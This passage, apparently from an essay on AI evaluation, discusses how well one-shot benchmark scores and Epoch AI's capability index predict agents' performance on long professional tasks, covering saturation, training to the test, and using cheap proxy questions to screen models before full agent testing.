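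Epoch AI has since changed its statistical method so it can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 99% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72% that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These probabilities are more informative than a ranking, but they still refer to one general capability.

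In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index by subject. At the time, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. It set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A software company that chose by the overall index would have picked the weaker of the two models for its work. The mistake would not have been large. The best score on the index has been rising by 14 points a year, so three points correspond to less than three months of progress.

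A comparison with Epoch AI's own work tasks is less reassuring. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were almost tied at the top of the index in November 2026, but Hong found them 17 points apart on the work tasks. A month earlier, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had tied on the work tasks, although the index makes it almost certain that Astra is the more capable model.

The index includes agentic benchmarks, such as those for software repair, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether one-shot scores predict performance on long tasks. Those benchmarks should make the index a better guide to work than exams alone, so if anything, the mismatch counts against exams as predictors. The work scores are also imprecise, because the October edition had 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points from task to task, the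 margin of error on the average difference across 11 tasks would be about 17 points.

GDPx, another test of professional work, also reverses the order of the two models. Kan and colleagues rank GPT-6.2 Astra above Claude Fable 5.2 on it, even though they consider Astra poor at software engineering. No single score can predict the leader on both tests. Some of the apparent failure of one-shot scores to predict performance may come from disagreement over what good work is.

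### Saturation and training for the test

Saturation makes a one-shot test worse at both comparing models and predicting their performance on long tasks. Once the best models all score between 95% and 98%, the remaining differences depend heavily on luck and errors in the answer key, and so do predictions based on them. In *APTBench*, most models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, which helps to explain why those scores predicted so little.

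Making exams harder keeps them useful only for a while. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Interactive tests also become saturated. The model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, where an agent has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. But it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests longer computer work, so that benchmark can still measure improvement.

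Training is a more serious problem. The correlations come from models trained in particular ways, and different training can raise one score without raising the other. If a developer trains its next model on thousands of exam questions, the exam score may rise while the agent does no better on multi-file tasks. If another developer trains on long coding projects, its agent may improve greatly with almost no change in its exam score. Hong and colleagues compare training a model for the benchmark to teaching a pupil to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The result for the Qwen3 models would fit this explanation but doesn't prove it.

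A proxy made of 100 questions would be especially easy to exploit. A developer could train a model on the visual puzzles that predict software repair, which would raise its predicted repair score without making it better at fixing bugs. The forecast can also fail without deliberate manipulation. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from the ones they used to choose the questions, for instance in its training, and they recommend updating that group of models regularly.

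Models can be trained for agent benchmarks in the same way, as the contamination of SWE-bench Verified shows. But a model trained on many real repositories has practised searching, editing and running tests, and some of that practice should carry over to other repositories, while practice with visual puzzles is much less likely to help with such work.

### When a cheap test is enough

A one-shot score is a reasonable proxy when the differences between models are large and mistakes are easy to correct. Song and colleagues suggest using it to track a model during training, or to decide which models deserve a full agent test. Suppose a company wants the best of 20 models for software repair. Running all of them on SWE-bench Verified would cost about $11,900 at the price above. Screening them with 100 short questions each and fully testing only the best four would cost about $2,600. The full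 test would correct any errors in how the screening ranked those four, so the company would miss the best model only if the screening had eliminated it.

The same score is a poor basis for choosing among the final four candidates. It is also a poor predictor of performance for a model whose developer has changed its training methods, or for an agent whose results depend heavily on its harness. A company that needs to know how often an agent will damage a ledger, or whether a client would accept its reports, has to check ledgers and reports the agent has worked on.

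Song and colleagues could choose predictive questions only because 14 models already had scores on the agent benchmarks. No such scores exist for unusual work, such as one company's revenue forecasts. The company would first have to run a dozen or so agents in its own folders to learn which exam questions predict their results, and by then it would already know which agent did best.
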